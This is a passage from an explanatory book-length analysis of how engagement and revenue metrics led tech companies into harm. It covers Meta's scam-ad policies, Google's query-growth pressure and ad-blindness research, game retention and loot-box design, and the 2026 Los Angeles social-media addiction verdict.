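Facebook was in a better position to find out because by April 2020 it was already changing downstream scoring more broadly in a few countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar. Researchers could compare what parties and publishers posted there before and after the change, although violence in both countries would make the results hard to interpret.

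## How did advertising systems come to tolerate scams and clutter?

Advertising pays for most of what people see on Facebook and Google. A worse feed may take months to drive users away, but a change to the ads can affect revenue the same day. The people who run ads therefore learn how a decision affects revenue long before they learn how it affects users' trust.

### How an ad auction works

Each time a user of the photo app scrolls to an ad slot, software holds an auction for it. In a common design, each advertiser bids an amount per click, and the software multiplies the bid by the estimated chance that this user will click. The ad with the highest result wins, and its advertiser pays just enough to beat the runner-up. With invented numbers:

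| Advertiser | Bid per click | Chance of a click | Value per view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake investment scheme | $1.25 | 4% | 5.0 cents |
| Shoe shop | $1.00 | 2% | 2.0 cents |
| Bank | $3.00 | 0.5% | 1.5 cents |

The scheme wins and pays 2 cents. If the app bans it, the shoe shop wins and pays 1.5 cents, so revenue from the slot falls by a quarter. The app could recover some of that by setting a price floor, a minimum that any winner must pay. With a floor of 1.8 cents, the shoe shop would pay 1.8 cents. The app could also raise its ad load, the number of ads it shows per visit, by selling a second slot.

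Fraudsters can often outbid honest sellers because they don't have to deliver anything. Even when they come second, their bids push up the price the winner pays.

All these settings take effect in the next auction. People who lose money to the scheme, or slowly learn to ignore ads, change their habits over weeks or months. By then, the team that changed the setting has moved on to other tests.

### Meta's scam ads

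In November and December 2025 Reuters published a series based on internal Meta documents. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces the series. In late 2024 Meta projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10 percent of its revenue that year, or $16 billion. The company estimated that it showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, and that these alone earned about $7 billion a year.

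The early documents describe neglect. In 2022 Meta rated scam ads a "low severity" problem and had invested little in detecting them automatically. By 2023, safety staff estimated, users were filing about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters messaging them, and Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96 percent. The staff's goal was to reduce that to 75 percent. Meanwhile, people who clicked on scam ads were likely to see more of them, because Meta's software picks ads to match each user's interests. This can happen without anyone intending it, since a click on one scam ad raises the estimated chance of a click on the next, which then does better in the auction.

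Meta banned an advertiser only if its automated systems were at least 95 percent certain of fraud. A company that follows this rule and takes no other action against suspected fraud is treating the loss of one honest advertiser as 19 times as bad as letting one fraudster continue, because the odds of fraud at that threshold are 95 to 5. Big spenders got more leeway. Meta blocked a small advertiser only after it had been flagged for financial fraud at least eight times, while some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 strikes without being blocked.

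Meta charged higher prices to advertisers below the threshold, a policy it called a penalty bid. If the photo app halves a suspect's value per view when it ranks the bids, the fake scheme counts for 2.5 cents and still wins, but it must pay 4 cents, because half of 4 matches the shoe shop's 2. That is twice what the app earned from the scam before. If the app instead cuts the value by four fifths, the scheme loses and the app earns 1.5 cents. A penalty therefore drives out scams with lower values per view and collects more from those that still win. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said that tests after the change showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue, so the policy seems to have cost Meta money overall.

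Stone called the 10 percent projection "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, but he declined to give a corrected figure. He also said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58 percent in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content in 2025. The fall in reports is encouraging, but it could also mean that people stopped reporting scams after Meta ignored their earlier reports.

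### A guardrail that protected revenue

According to a February document, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15 percent of its total revenue in the first half of 2025. "We have specific revenue guardrails," the manager in charge wrote. Meta took in about $90 billion in those six months, so the limit was about $135 million. Revenue lost from honest ads that the team blocked by mistake also counted toward the limit.

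This guardrail limited how much revenue a team could give up to remove scams, whereas guardrails usually protect users from teams pursuing revenue. The higher-risk scam ads brought in about $3.5 billion every six months. If Meta lost all the revenue from each ad it removed, the team could have removed only about 4 percent of them before reaching the limit. The real loss per ad would be smaller because another advertiser takes the slot. But even if Meta lost only a quarter of the revenue from each ad, as the photo app does when it bans the fake scheme, the team would have had to stop at about 15 percent.

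A fixed limit on how much revenue a company can lose by removing scams also gets tighter as scams bring in a larger share of its revenue. If scams bring in 1 percent, a limit of 0.15 percent of total revenue lets the company give up 15 percent of its scam revenue. If they bring in 10 percent, the same limit lets it give up only 1.5 percent.

Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. Meta's targets partly support him. It planned to cut the share of revenue from scams and other banned ads from 10.1 percent in 2024 to 7.3 percent by the end of 2025, a drop almost 19 times the limit. Unless the limit was soft, Meta could hardly meet both numbers without replacing nearly all the lost revenue with legitimate ads. But the manager evidently took the limit seriously enough to tell colleagues to be cautious.

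Meta's experience with Chinese advertisers suggests what an anti-fraud team could do with more freedom. In 2024, Chinese companies spent over $18 billion on advertising to Meta's users abroad, about 19 percent of it on scams and other banned ads. A new anti-fraud team cut that share to 9 percent in the second half of the year. At 2024 spending levels, the difference is worth about $1.8 billion a year, or 1.1 percent of Meta's revenue. That is seven times the limit Meta set for the following half-year.

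After a change of strategy and "follow-up from Zuck", Meta asked the team to pause, and later disbanded it. By mid-2025 the share was back to about 16 percent. Stone said the team was always temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide. Reuters couldn't establish exactly what Zuckerberg had said.

In May 2025, Meta staff found 800 accounts that had run $28 million of rule-breaking ads in a month. One employee asked whether Meta would punish the Chinese agencies behind most of the spending. A colleague said it wouldn't, because "the revenue impact is too high". The enforcement team proposed closing accounts responsible for $2.8 million, but first wanted to check that the people working on ad growth wouldn't object. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said these numbers weren't final and that the company had removed many dozens of accounts.

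Drift explains the early neglect better than it explains these later decisions. According to a November 2024 document, the riskiest scam ads earned $3.5 billion every six months, almost certainly more than any regulatory settlement would cost. The document also recorded that leaders had decided to act only when regulators were about to. Stone denied that this was Meta's policy. If the document is accurate, people with authority knew about the harm and had weighed the revenue against the likely fines.

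### Pressure from regulators

Meta's staff believed checking every advertiser's identity would reduce scams. They estimated the checks would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8 percent of revenue. Meta decided to require them only where the law did.

Taiwan required advertiser verification in 2024, with a fine of $180,000 for every unverified scam ad. Meta staff calculated that the fines for ignoring the rule would exceed the company's total profits in Taiwan, and Meta complied. In Meta's tests in Taiwan and Singapore, verification immediately reduced scam ads by up to 29 percent. Taiwan's government reports a 96 percent fall in investment scam ads, but it had also built its own system to scan for them.

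Many fraudsters advertise in several countries at once. When Meta blocked one of their ads in Taiwan, its auction software showed the ad more often in the other countries, which moved some of the harm there. Nobody had to decide to do this, but Meta's analysts noticed and wrote that the harm would shift along with the revenue.

In Japan, regulators judged Meta partly by searching its public Ad Library for scams. Meta's staff found out which search terms people used, ran the same searches and deleted the fraudulent ads until the searches turned up none for several days. Stone replied that deleting an ad from the library also removes it from Meta's platforms. That is a benefit, but mainly for ads that a regulator might search for. Meta's response to the regulators' metric is an example of Campbell's law, and the company adopted the tactic in other countries.

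After the first Reuters story, two US senators urged the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Trade Commission to investigate. The US Virgin Islands sued Meta in December 2025, and the European Commission asked the company for information about scam ads. Meta disputes the lawsuit's claims. It says advertisers it considers verified now provide 70 percent of its revenue, up from the 55 percent recorded in its documents for 2024.

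### How Google's search team got a query target

Clutter is less harmful than fraud, and Google's emails about it show the pressure building at an earlier stage. The emails became public through *United States v. Google*, the antitrust case that the Justice Department brought in 2020.

On 5 February 2019 Google's ads executives declared a "code yellow", an internal emergency, because search revenue was weak. The email announcing it, which Fisher and Dischler forwarded to the head of search (*Search revenue code yellow*), listed slow growth in queries as the first of three causes and asked the search and Chrome teams to investigate. The emergency would end once the numbers had met the forecast for at least a week and launches were on track to meet the revenue targets (OKRs).

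In an email thread from that week, the search team was already arguing about what it owed the ads team. *Getting ridiculous* (Gomes, Fox and Thakur, 2023) discusses a planned company goal of increasing commercial queries, the searches people make when they want to buy something, by 2 percent. Nick Fox compared Google to a factory where the ads team sets the price of each widget and the search team controls how many are made. The ads team felt that it was doing its part and the search team wasn't.

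Shashi Thakur objected that better search can mean fewer queries. He compared search to a mall where each product a shopper looks at is a query and each purchase is an ad click. A good mall helps people find things quickly, so they look at fewer products on each visit but come back more often. Bing's engineers had reached the same conclusion after the bug that raised their query count.

On 4 February a colleague asked them to remove the number from the company-wide goal, because she feared that a leak would raise investors' expectations. Fox still wanted to agree on a target with the ads team, and he suggested not counting changes that made searching more efficient. If one change added 2 percent to queries and another saved people time and removed 2 percent, the team would report 2 percent growth when there was none, and only the first change would help it meet its goal. Thakur replied that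 the two kinds of change couldn't be separated, because they affected the same product and the same user.

Fox thought the search team's approach was right. He wrote that the ads team's approach produced strong revenue growth and also "2.5 screens of ads on mobile queries". Ben Gomes, who ran search, ended the thread by worrying that the team was "getting too close to the money" and thinking only about growth.

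### The Chrome change that users liked

The pressure continued after the code yellow ended in March. In *Important SQV Update* (Dischler, 2023), an email thread from late April and early May 2019, Dischler and colleagues discussed a change to Chrome's address bar that had been live for seven months and had reduced the number of searches. Anil Sabharwal, who led Chrome, wrote that everyone agreed undoing it would be worse for users. When Google turned the change off for some people as an experiment, users on Reddit reported a bug.

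Sabharwal asked to keep the change and offered other features that would add queries. Jerry Dischler, of the ads team, replied that without more queries Google would miss its plan, the sales team would miss its quota for a second quarter and the share price would fall. He asked, "how badly do we want to hit our numbers this quarter?" He also wrote that he was proud of Google's "pure approach" and didn't want to poison any team's culture. They did not settle the question in the thread.

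Even if Chrome kept the change, its team had now accepted that it would need to offset a feature that helped users but reduced searches. Sabharwal wrote that, knowing what they now knew, they probably wouldn't have launched the change until they could balance it with others that added queries.

Google says the search team resisted. In March 2019 Gomes wrote that Google could easily raise queries in the short term by hurting users, for instance by turning off spelling correction. At the trial he explained that he had been "discussing things we would never do", Search Engine Land's *Ex-Google search head worried his team was too involved with ads* reports. He also testified that he "did not care for queries as a metric", according to The Star's *Google’s 2019 ‘Code Yellow’ blurred line between search, ads* (2023). After the emergency, Google created a metric that counted groups of queries instead.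 The emails are good evidence that the search team was under pressure, but they don't show that Google launched a harmful change because of it. About a year later Prabhakar Raghavan, who had run advertising, replaced Gomes as head of search.

Advertisers had less protection than users. According to a Google pricing paper released by the U.S. Department of Justice (2023), the company had a model for predicting how small changes would affect users' long-run attention to ads, but none for how advertisers would respond to small price increases. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in search and search text ads. He found that Google had raised ad prices in steps small enough for advertisers to mistake for ordinary auction fluctuations. Google had argued that the higher prices reflected better ads.

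### How Google measured ad blindness

The model for users came from years of experiments, which *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) summarizes. People who see many poor ads learn to ignore ads, which the researchers call ads blindness, while people who see good ones learn to click more.

An ordinary A/B test can't isolate this learning. If Google shows one group more ads for three months and the group clicks on a smaller share of them, the extra ads may just be worse. Seasons and product changes also shift the extra ads' immediate effect on clicks, often by more than the effect of learning.

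Hohnhold and colleagues first measured users' learning by adding a period after the test in which both groups saw identical ads. Any remaining difference in clicking must come from what the groups learned earlier. This method gave a result only after the test ended, so they added a second comparison. Each day, they showed the new version to a fresh random set of users who normally saw the old one. These users saw the same ads that day as the long-term test group, but only the long-term group had had months to learn. Across ten changes to ad load and ranking, users' willingness to click moved toward a new level along an exponential curve, quickly at first and then more slowly.

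A search engine's revenue can be split into

users × tasks per user × queries per task × ads per query × clicks per ad × price per click.

More ads per query raise revenue at once, and blindness then lowers clicks per ad. If a change raises revenue by a fraction s immediately, and eventually changes users' willingness to click by a fraction L, then with everything else constant, revenue after t weeks is

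(1 + s) × (1 + L × (1 − e^(−t/τ)))

times its old level, where τ sets how fast users learn. Suppose extra ads raise revenue by 6 percent, users end up 8 percent less willing to click, and τ is eight weeks:

| Time since the change | Revenue compared with before |
|---|---|
| At once | +6.0% |
| 2 weeks | +4.1% |
| 8 weeks | +0.6% |
| 12 weeks | −0.6% |
| 1 year | −2.5% |

A two-week test would approve the extra ads, and they would lose money from about the tenth week.

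Google used its measurements to predict the learning based on ad quality, and added the prediction to the metric it used to judge new tests. In 2011 it changed its auction to account for the long-term effect of showing each ad, giving more weight to whether users were satisfied after clicking. It also cut the ad load on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that this cut was good for both users and the business.

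This is a company's account of its own success, and the model rests on few data points because each one took a study of about three months. The cut in mobile ad load also seems inconsistent with Fox's 2.5 screens of ads a few years later. Both can be true, because ad load is an average over all searches and ads are concentrated on the searches that make money, but people doing those searches may not have noticed much of a reduction.

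### Why measurement led to restraint at Google

Users who ignored ads cost Google money, so a better forecast of revenue was enough to justify fewer ads. Google's researchers didn't need to persuade anyone to value users' attention for its own sake. Because the forecast was part of the metric, nobody had to argue for users at each launch review, as the supporters of Instagram's hidden like counts had to.

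The same measurements might have justified more ads elsewhere. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) gave Facebook users a browser extension that hid 82 percent of ads, and their time on the site rose by only 6 percent. A company that judged its ads by time spent would conclude that users hardly mind them. Facebook also had the means to measure slow effects through a long-term holdout group, which Collis describes in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*.

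Scams are harder to catch this way because most of the cost falls on the victim. One victim Reuters interviewed, a former Canadian army officer, lost C$40,000 to a fraudster who had taken over a friend's Facebook account. If he had then stopped using Facebook, Meta would have lost only the small amount it earned from showing him ads. Even a perfect forecast of Meta's revenue would include that small amount but not the C$40,000. Taiwan's fines, by contrast, made each scam ad expensive for Meta itself.

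A company may disregard even a good long-term metric when it has a quarterly target to meet. When Dischler asked how badly Google wanted to hit its numbers, the quarter had about eight weeks left. In the example above, revenue would still be higher than before the extra ads when the quarter closed.

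## How did games come to be built around return visits and spending?

A boxed game was paid for before anyone played it, but a free game earns nothing until people come back and watch ads or buy things, so studios have openly designed free games to encourage return visits and spending. Google's ads team relied on colleagues in search to supply queries, whereas the same designers at a free-to-play studio can control both the game and what it sells. They can make a level harder and then sell extra lives to get past it. Studios may not have planned to earn so much from people prone to gambling problems.

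### Retention and revenue

Studios track retention, the share of new players who open the game again 1, 7 and 30 days after installing it. They also track average revenue per daily active user (ARPDAU), which is a day's revenue divided by the number of people who played that day.

Suppose 1,000 people install a puzzle game on the same day. If 400 open it the next day, 150 a week later and 50 after 30 days, its retention figures are 40, 15 and 5 percent. If the average player opens the game on 12 different days and average revenue per daily active user (ARPDAU) is 10 cents, each new player brings in $1.20. A studio that spends $1 on advertising to attract each player makes 20 cents per player. If the average drops to 9 days, the studio loses 10 cents per player.

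The mobile studio SayGames releases levels early, then adjusts their difficulty after checking how many players fail, quit, use boosters or watch ads for rewards, according to PocketGamer.biz's *How SayGames uses game analytics to balance difficulty in hybrid puzzle games*.

### How fifty players can decide a revenue test

Most players of a free game pay nothing, and a few, whom the industry calls whales, pay a great deal. Suppose the puzzle game sells costumes one at a time, and the studio tests selling them in loot boxes, purchases with random contents. Each group in the test has 10,000 players, and the figures cover a month:

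| | Players per group | Spending each, single items | Spending each, loot boxes | Change in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-payers | 9,500 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Ordinary buyers | 450 | $10 | $8 | −$900 |
| Heavy spenders | 50 | $500 | $550 | +$2,500 |

Revenue rises from $29,500 to $31,100, or 5.4 percent, although nine in ten paying players spend less. The heavy spenders are 0.5 percent of the players but provide about 85 percent of the revenue, so their reaction determines the test's result.

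Heavy spenders also make the test very noisy. Random assignment could easily put ten more of them in one group than in the other, which would shift revenue by $5,000, three times the real effect. The studio would need nearly 80 times as many players to detect a 5.4 percent gain reliably. Even then, it couldn't tell from the average whether the fifty were wealthy enthusiasts or people who were unable to stop spending.

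### Matching players so that they don't leave

Online games usually pair opponents of similar skill, on the assumption that people enjoy fair matches. Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues questioned this assumption in *EOMM* (2017), using data from the publisher Electronic Arts (EA), where most of them worked. In one EA game, 5.1 percent of players who had just lost three matches in a row stopped playing for at least a week, compared with about 2.7 percent of players who had lost two and then won.

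Their system first uses skill ratings to estimate how likely each player is to win, lose or draw against every other waiting player. It then predicts, mainly from recent matches, how likely each player is to leave after each result. For players i and j, the combined risk is

risk(i, j) = Σ P(result) × [cᵢ(result) + cⱼ(result)],

where c is a player's chance of leaving after that result. The system chooses the set of pairs with the smallest total risk.

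Imagine four waiting players. Two are strong and have just lost twice, and two are weak and have just won twice. Fair matching pairs strong with strong and weak with weak. The optimized system pairs each strong player with a weak one. If the strong players then win 90 percent of the time, EA's figures give these chances of leaving:

| | Fair matches | Optimized matches |
|---|---|---|
| Strong player after two losses | 3.9% | 2.9% |
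| Weak player after two wins | 4.3% | 4.8% |
| Average | 4.1% | 3.9% |

Fewer players leave overall, but more of the weak players leave because they are given games they will probably lose. This doesn't show in the total because the objective counts only how many players leave, not who they are or whether they had good reason to stop.

Chen and colleagues tested the system in a simulation based on 36.9 million real matches. They counted a player as retained if that player would play again within eight hours. With 500 players waiting, optimized matching retained 261.2 players per round, fair matching 259.2 and random matching 259.7. Across pools of 200 to 500 players, optimized matching retained an average of 0.7 percent more players than fair matching, but in a pool of 100, fair matching retained 1.2 percent more than optimized matching. They calculate that a 0.7 percent gain would compound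 to 15 percent over 20 matches. But nearly half the players in their simulation stop after each match, so very few would play 20.

The gain is therefore small, and the paper doesn't report using the system in a live game. It is more revealing that, according to Chen and colleagues, a company could replace retention with play time or spending and the rest of the method would work the same way.

### Difficulty that keeps people playing

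Xue and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment for Maximized Engagement in Digital Games*, describe a system that EA did use in live games. It treats a game as a network of levels and attempts, and sets the difficulty to keep players in the network for as long as possible. In a simple version, the expected number of rounds a player has left is

R = 1 + w(1 − a)S + (1 − w)(1 − b)T.

Here w is the chance of passing the level, a is the chance of quitting after passing, and b is the chance of quitting after failing. S is the expected number of rounds for a player who starts the next level, and T is the expected number for a player who retries the same level.

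Suppose a player quits after 5 percent of wins and 20 percent of losses, and otherwise plays an average of 20 more rounds after a win or 10 more after a loss. Making the level easier, so that the chance of winning rises from 30 to 60 percent, increases expected play from 12.3 to 15.6 rounds, including the current one. This probably helps a frustrated player. On the last level, though, no rounds follow a win, and the same change reduces expected play from 6.6 to 4.2 rounds. A system that maximizes play would make that level harder, even for someone who just wanted to finish.

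Xue and colleagues report that adjusting difficulty raised engagement by up to 9 percent across several EA games, with a neutral effect on revenue. Many players suspected something worse, and a November 2020 lawsuit alleged that EA secretly weakened players' teams in FIFA Ultimate Team to make them buy packs of random footballers, according to PC Gamer's *FIFA 'dynamic difficulty' lawsuit dropped after plaintiffs talk to EA's engineers*. EA denies adjusting difficulty in the Ultimate Team modes of its FIFA, Madden and NHL games. It says in *Fair Play & Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment* that it gave the plaintiffs technical details and access to its engineers before they dropped the case. That is fairly good evidence that EA didn't adjust difficulty in Ultimate Team, but it doesn't rule out such adjustments in other games.

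Frustrating players may also reduce a game's revenue. In *Personalized games*, Ascarza, Netzer and Runge used a large randomized trial to study difficulty in a free-to-play game. Players given an easier game bought fewer extras per round, but on average they played on one more day and for ten more rounds, and overall revenue rose, as Columbia Business School's *Easier Games, More Revenue* explains. A studio that looked only at purchases per round would have kept the harder version and earned less.

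### The Fortnite purchase button

In December 2022 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, of tricking players into buying things. A player could trigger a charge with one button press while waking the game from sleep mode, waiting for it to load or trying to preview an item, according to Fenwick's *FTC's Aggressive Enforcement of Children's Privacy and Dark Patterns*.

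The National Law Review reports that Epic received over a million complaints and concerns about such charges, some from its own employees, but continued the practices for more than three years. Epic's fraud and risk consultant had recommended asking for a card's security code, a step that "prevents kids from using mom's credit card without her permission". By the time Epic took the advice, it had billed cardholders for millions of purchases of V-Bucks, the game's currency, and the FTC says many were unauthorized.

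A company might add a one-press purchase button simply to make buying easier. If it tests the button by counting purchases, accidental ones make the button look more successful. This could explain why Epic adopted the button, but not why it kept it after so many complaints. According to Venable's *Ready, Aim, Fire* (2022), the FTC also alleged that Epic had purposely made its cancel and refund features harder to find. Epic agreed to pay $245 million in a settlement, so no court tested the claims. The FTC later made the order final.

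### Star Wars Battlefront II

EA retreated much faster in November 2017. It was about to launch *Star Wars Battlefront II*, a full-price game whose loot boxes could contain cards that made characters stronger. Players with early access estimated that unlocking Darth Vader would take about 40 hours. EA defended the design on Reddit as giving players "a sense of pride and accomplishment", and the comment became the most downvoted in the site's history. EA cut the price of major characters by 75 percent, then switched off real-money purchases just before the official launch. Purchases returned in 2018, but only for items that changed how characters looked.

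EA's critics protested publicly and all at once, just when the company needed people to buy the game. That gave them an advantage over *Fortnite*'s customers, who mostly complained one at a time. EA still uses random rewards despite its retreat, selling card packs in its football games.

### Do loot boxes lead to problem gambling?

The European age-rating body PEGI found loot boxes in only 2 to 3 percent of console and PC games, but *Better than industry self-regulation* reports them in 36 percent of the most-played PC games on the Steam store.

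Spending on loot boxes is consistently linked to problem gambling. In *Video game loot boxes are linked to problem gambling*, Zendle and Cairns (2018) surveyed 7,422 gamers and found that loot-box spending shared 5.4 percent of its variation with problem gambling severity, compared with 0.4 percent for other in-game purchases. *Loot boxes, problem gambling and problem video gaming* (2021) reviewed 13 publications, 12 of which found a positive link. The average correlation was a modest 0.27, equivalent to about 7 percent of shared variation.

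Loot box buying and problem gambling could be linked because loot boxes lead people to gamble, because gamblers like loot boxes, or because impulsive people like both. *Loot Boxes, Gambling, and Problem Gambling Among Young People* found that buyers had 4.4 times the odds of problem gambling that non-buyers had, even after adjusting for impulsivity and other gambling. Impulsivity seems unlikely to explain the whole link, but a survey taken at one time can't show which behaviour came first.

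*A longitudinal replication study testing migration from video game loot boxes* (Palmer, Brooks and Clark, 2025) followed young Canadian gamers for six months. Among those who didn't gamble at the start, people who had spent more on loot boxes later spent more on gambling. Loot-box spending also predicted who would start gambling, but only in an analysis that drew on an earlier, larger study. Only 54 of the 83 non-gamblers completed the second survey, so the new evidence is limited.

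*Scrutinizing the Gateway Relationship Between Gaming and Gambling Disorder* reviews five studies that followed adolescents. All five found that early exposure predicted later gambling problems, although some measured exposure to gambling ads. The four relevant adult studies were evenly split. Loot boxes may well lead some young people to gamble, but the evidence that they cause gambling problems is much weaker than the evidence that the two are correlated.

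Studios may profit from people with gambling problems even if loot boxes don't cause those problems. In Palmer and colleagues' first survey, the median gambler had spent $240 on loot boxes in the past year, and the median non-gambler $15. For items sold directly, the medians were $280 and $70, a much smaller gap proportionally. Not all gamblers have a gambling problem, but *Loot box spending is associated with greater distress* reports that people at the highest risk of gambling harm spend more on loot boxes at every income level, so wealth can't explain the pattern.

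Studios chose to raise spending, but games best fit the account of drift in how their designs could come to target people with gambling problems without anyone intending it. If these people are overrepresented among the heavy spenders whose purchases determine the results of revenue tests, a studio that keeps whatever earns most will select for designs that work on them, even if nobody has thought about who they are. Since 2018 it has been harder for studios to claim they didn't know, because the research is public and they can see how much each player spends.

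### New rules

Brazil adopted a law in September 2025 that bans loot boxes in games aimed at minors or likely to attract them. Since June 2026, PEGI has rated games that sell random items at least 16, which moved *EA Sports FC* up from 3, according to *EU Digital Fairness Act and Games* (Petrov, 2026).

Britain still relies on the industry to regulate loot boxes itself. DCMS's *Government steps up industry pressure on loot box protections* (2026) reports that 45 percent of the nearly 2,500 children in a survey for the UK government had spent money on them. The trade body Ukie agreed to promote a plan for better age checks, clearer information and regular reporting. South Korea's experience suggests that a law may work better. *Better than industry self-regulation* found that mobile games complied better with the country's enforced law on disclosing odds than games elsewhere did with voluntary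 rules.

In November 2026 the European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would ban selling loot boxes to anyone under 18, ban minors from buying competitive advantages, and require games to show the real-money price of items sold in virtual currency. It isn't law yet, and would apply 12 months after entering into force, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Industry groups call it "unworkable, unjustified and disproportionate". They fear that regulators would treat every game rated below 18 as aimed at children, including games that PEGI rates 16 because they sell loot boxes.

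Adults could still buy loot boxes, but games would have to disclose the odds and let players switch the boxes off. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Digital Fairness Act* that players could also disable features that a company designed to encourage compulsive use, or could reasonably have foreseen would encourage it. Regulators therefore wouldn't have to prove that a studio meant to make its game compulsive.

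## Did nobody intend it?

Even where regulators don't have to prove intent, intent matters for deciding whom to blame and affects which remedies work. Better measurement helps if leaders don't know their company is hurting people, but it does little if they know and prefer the revenue.

The records of social media, advertising and games support four competing explanations: nobody chose the outcome, leaders knew about the harm and carried on, companies that showed restraint lost out to competitors, or users got what they wanted.

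### Nobody chose the outcome

The best argument for drift is that nobody ever approved the overall result in a meeting. YouTube's engineers needed about 150 small gains in one year to reach a billion hours, and nobody had to judge their combined effect on viewers. Some decisions also suggest that the companies were not indifferent to users. Facebook adopted its interaction score partly to make the site better for people, and expected them to spend less time there as a result.

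Drift explains how a harmful feature gets into a product better than it explains why the feature stays after staff have measured and reported the harm.

### Leaders knew and carried on

After a jury found against Meta in March 2026, New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, said its executives "disregarded warnings from their own employees". In some cases, a person with authority heard a specific warning and put a metric first. Zuckerberg did this with reshared posts in 2020, and, if Volichenko's testimony is right, Instagram's leaders did it with break reminders.

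Meta's reply, that the state was "cherry picking select documents", has some merit. Suppose a company's leaders receive 200 warnings a year, act on 150, and wrongly dismiss 20 of the rest. Jurors who see only those 20 will think the leaders never listen. To judge whether the leaders listened too little, jurors would also need to know how many warnings were false alarms and how many the leaders acted on. The reply is weaker when leaders believed a warning but rejected it because of what the company would lose by acting on it.

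### Competition punished restraint

Suppose two rival photo apps are each deciding whether to send the evening message, with these quarterly profits in millions of dollars:

| | B holds back | B sends it |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A 100, B 100 | A 70, B 120 |
| A sends it | A 120, B 70 | A 85, B 85 |

Each app earns more by sending the message, whatever the other does, yet both would earn more if neither sent it. A leader who dislikes the message and holds back alone loses $15 million or $20 million a quarter. Holding back may not even change what users experience, since many of them will get the rival's message instead.

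If this is what happened, companies would have reason to welcome a rule that binds all of them, because it would raise each app's profit from 85 to 100. If both apps would earn 110 by sending the message, they aren't trapped and would have reason to fight the rule. Games industry groups are fighting the EU's bill, and Meta chose to verify all advertisers only where the law required it. Companies can also oppose a rule because it is badly drafted or burdens them more than their rivals, so their opposition is weak evidence that they weren't trapped.

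Better evidence comes from companies that could have held back, even though competition made that expensive. Google's ads team was pressing for more queries while Google held what a judge later ruled was an illegal monopoly. Meta limited the revenue it would lose to fighting scams to 0.15 percent, which would hardly have threatened its survival. Zuckerberg also controls a majority of Meta's shareholder votes, so investors can't remove him for accepting a lower profit.

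### Users got what they preferred

On this view, there was little harm for anyone to intend. The best evidence for it comes from asking people about their experience rather than counting their visits. Twitter users slightly preferred the tweets that the algorithm chose, and people whose feeds Stray and colleagues redesigned to benefit society reported slightly worse experiences. According to Good Morning America, Mosseri testified in Los Angeles that users don't like it when Instagram removes options. Adults may also reasonably choose a pleasure that isn't good for them.

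But Mosseri, while rejecting the word "addiction", also said that "problematic use" was "real", and described it as spending too much time on Instagram. The economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tried to measure the problem in *Digital Addiction* (2022), a randomized experiment that paid some people to cut their phone use and let others set limits on it. They estimated that self-control problems cause 31 percent of social media use. If so, people want most of their social media use, but nearly a third of it is the kind that Kleinberg and colleagues compared to eating potato chips.

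Users can also trap one another. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues found in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023) that college students wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks if their friends stayed on it, but would have paid $28 to have everyone, themselves included, leave. Their use of TikTok was evidence that they didn't want to be left out, but not that they were glad it existed.

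An average also reveals little about the few people a product hurts badly, and the lawsuits are about them.

### Intending, foreseeing, ignoring and failing to look

"They meant to do it" can describe several states of mind. At the photo app, the leaders who let a team hide the off switch for notifications could have been in any of these:

| State of mind | What the leaders think |
|---|---|
| Intending | They want people who are trying to switch notifications off to fail |
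| Foreseeing | They know many users will waste time looking for the switch, and accept it |
| Ignoring | The support team warns them of a likely problem, and they neither check nor act |
| Failing to look | They never ask, though asking would be easy |

These roughly match purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence, the four levels of culpability in the Model Penal Code, a 1962 template for American criminal law.

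One way to tell intention from foresight is to ask whether the plan would have failed without the harm. Hiding the switch would have achieved nothing if every user had found it at once, so the team intended people not to find it. The plan would have worked just as well if nobody had been annoyed, so the team at most foresaw the annoyance. A company can therefore intend compulsive use, because it wants the visits, without intending the misery some users feel afterwards.

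An organization can foresee a harm and still be right to go ahead. In the New Mexico trial, according to Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era*, testimony revealed that Meta had encrypted chats by default despite internal warnings that this would make child predators harder to investigate. But encryption also protects the privacy of other users, including children. Whether Meta was right depends on how large the harm and the benefit were, and on what it did to reduce the harm.

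### The Los Angeles verdict

On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury decided the first of thousands of similar lawsuits to reach trial. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known in court papers as K.G.M., had started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9. She said that using them had become addictive and contributed to depression, body dysmorphia and suicidal thoughts, CBS News reports. A federal law, Section 230, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so her lawyers concentrated on design features such as autoplay and endless feeds (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

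In the *Verdict Form* (2026) of the Superior Court of California, County of Los Angeles, the jurors found that YouTube was negligent and that its negligence was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M. They also found that YouTube knew, or should reasonably have known, that its design was dangerous or likely to be dangerous to minors, and that it failed to give a warning that a reasonable company would have given. MLex reports the same findings on knowledge and warnings for Meta.

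Punitive damages required stronger proof than most civil claims, which need only be more likely true than not. On a separate *Verdict Form*, the jurors agreed that K.G.M. had proved "by clear and convincing evidence" that each company acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud".

The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and held Meta 70 percent responsible and YouTube 30 percent. Meta's share, $4.2 million, is about what the company took in every 12 minutes in early 2025. The verdict matters to Meta mainly because so many other people are suing it.

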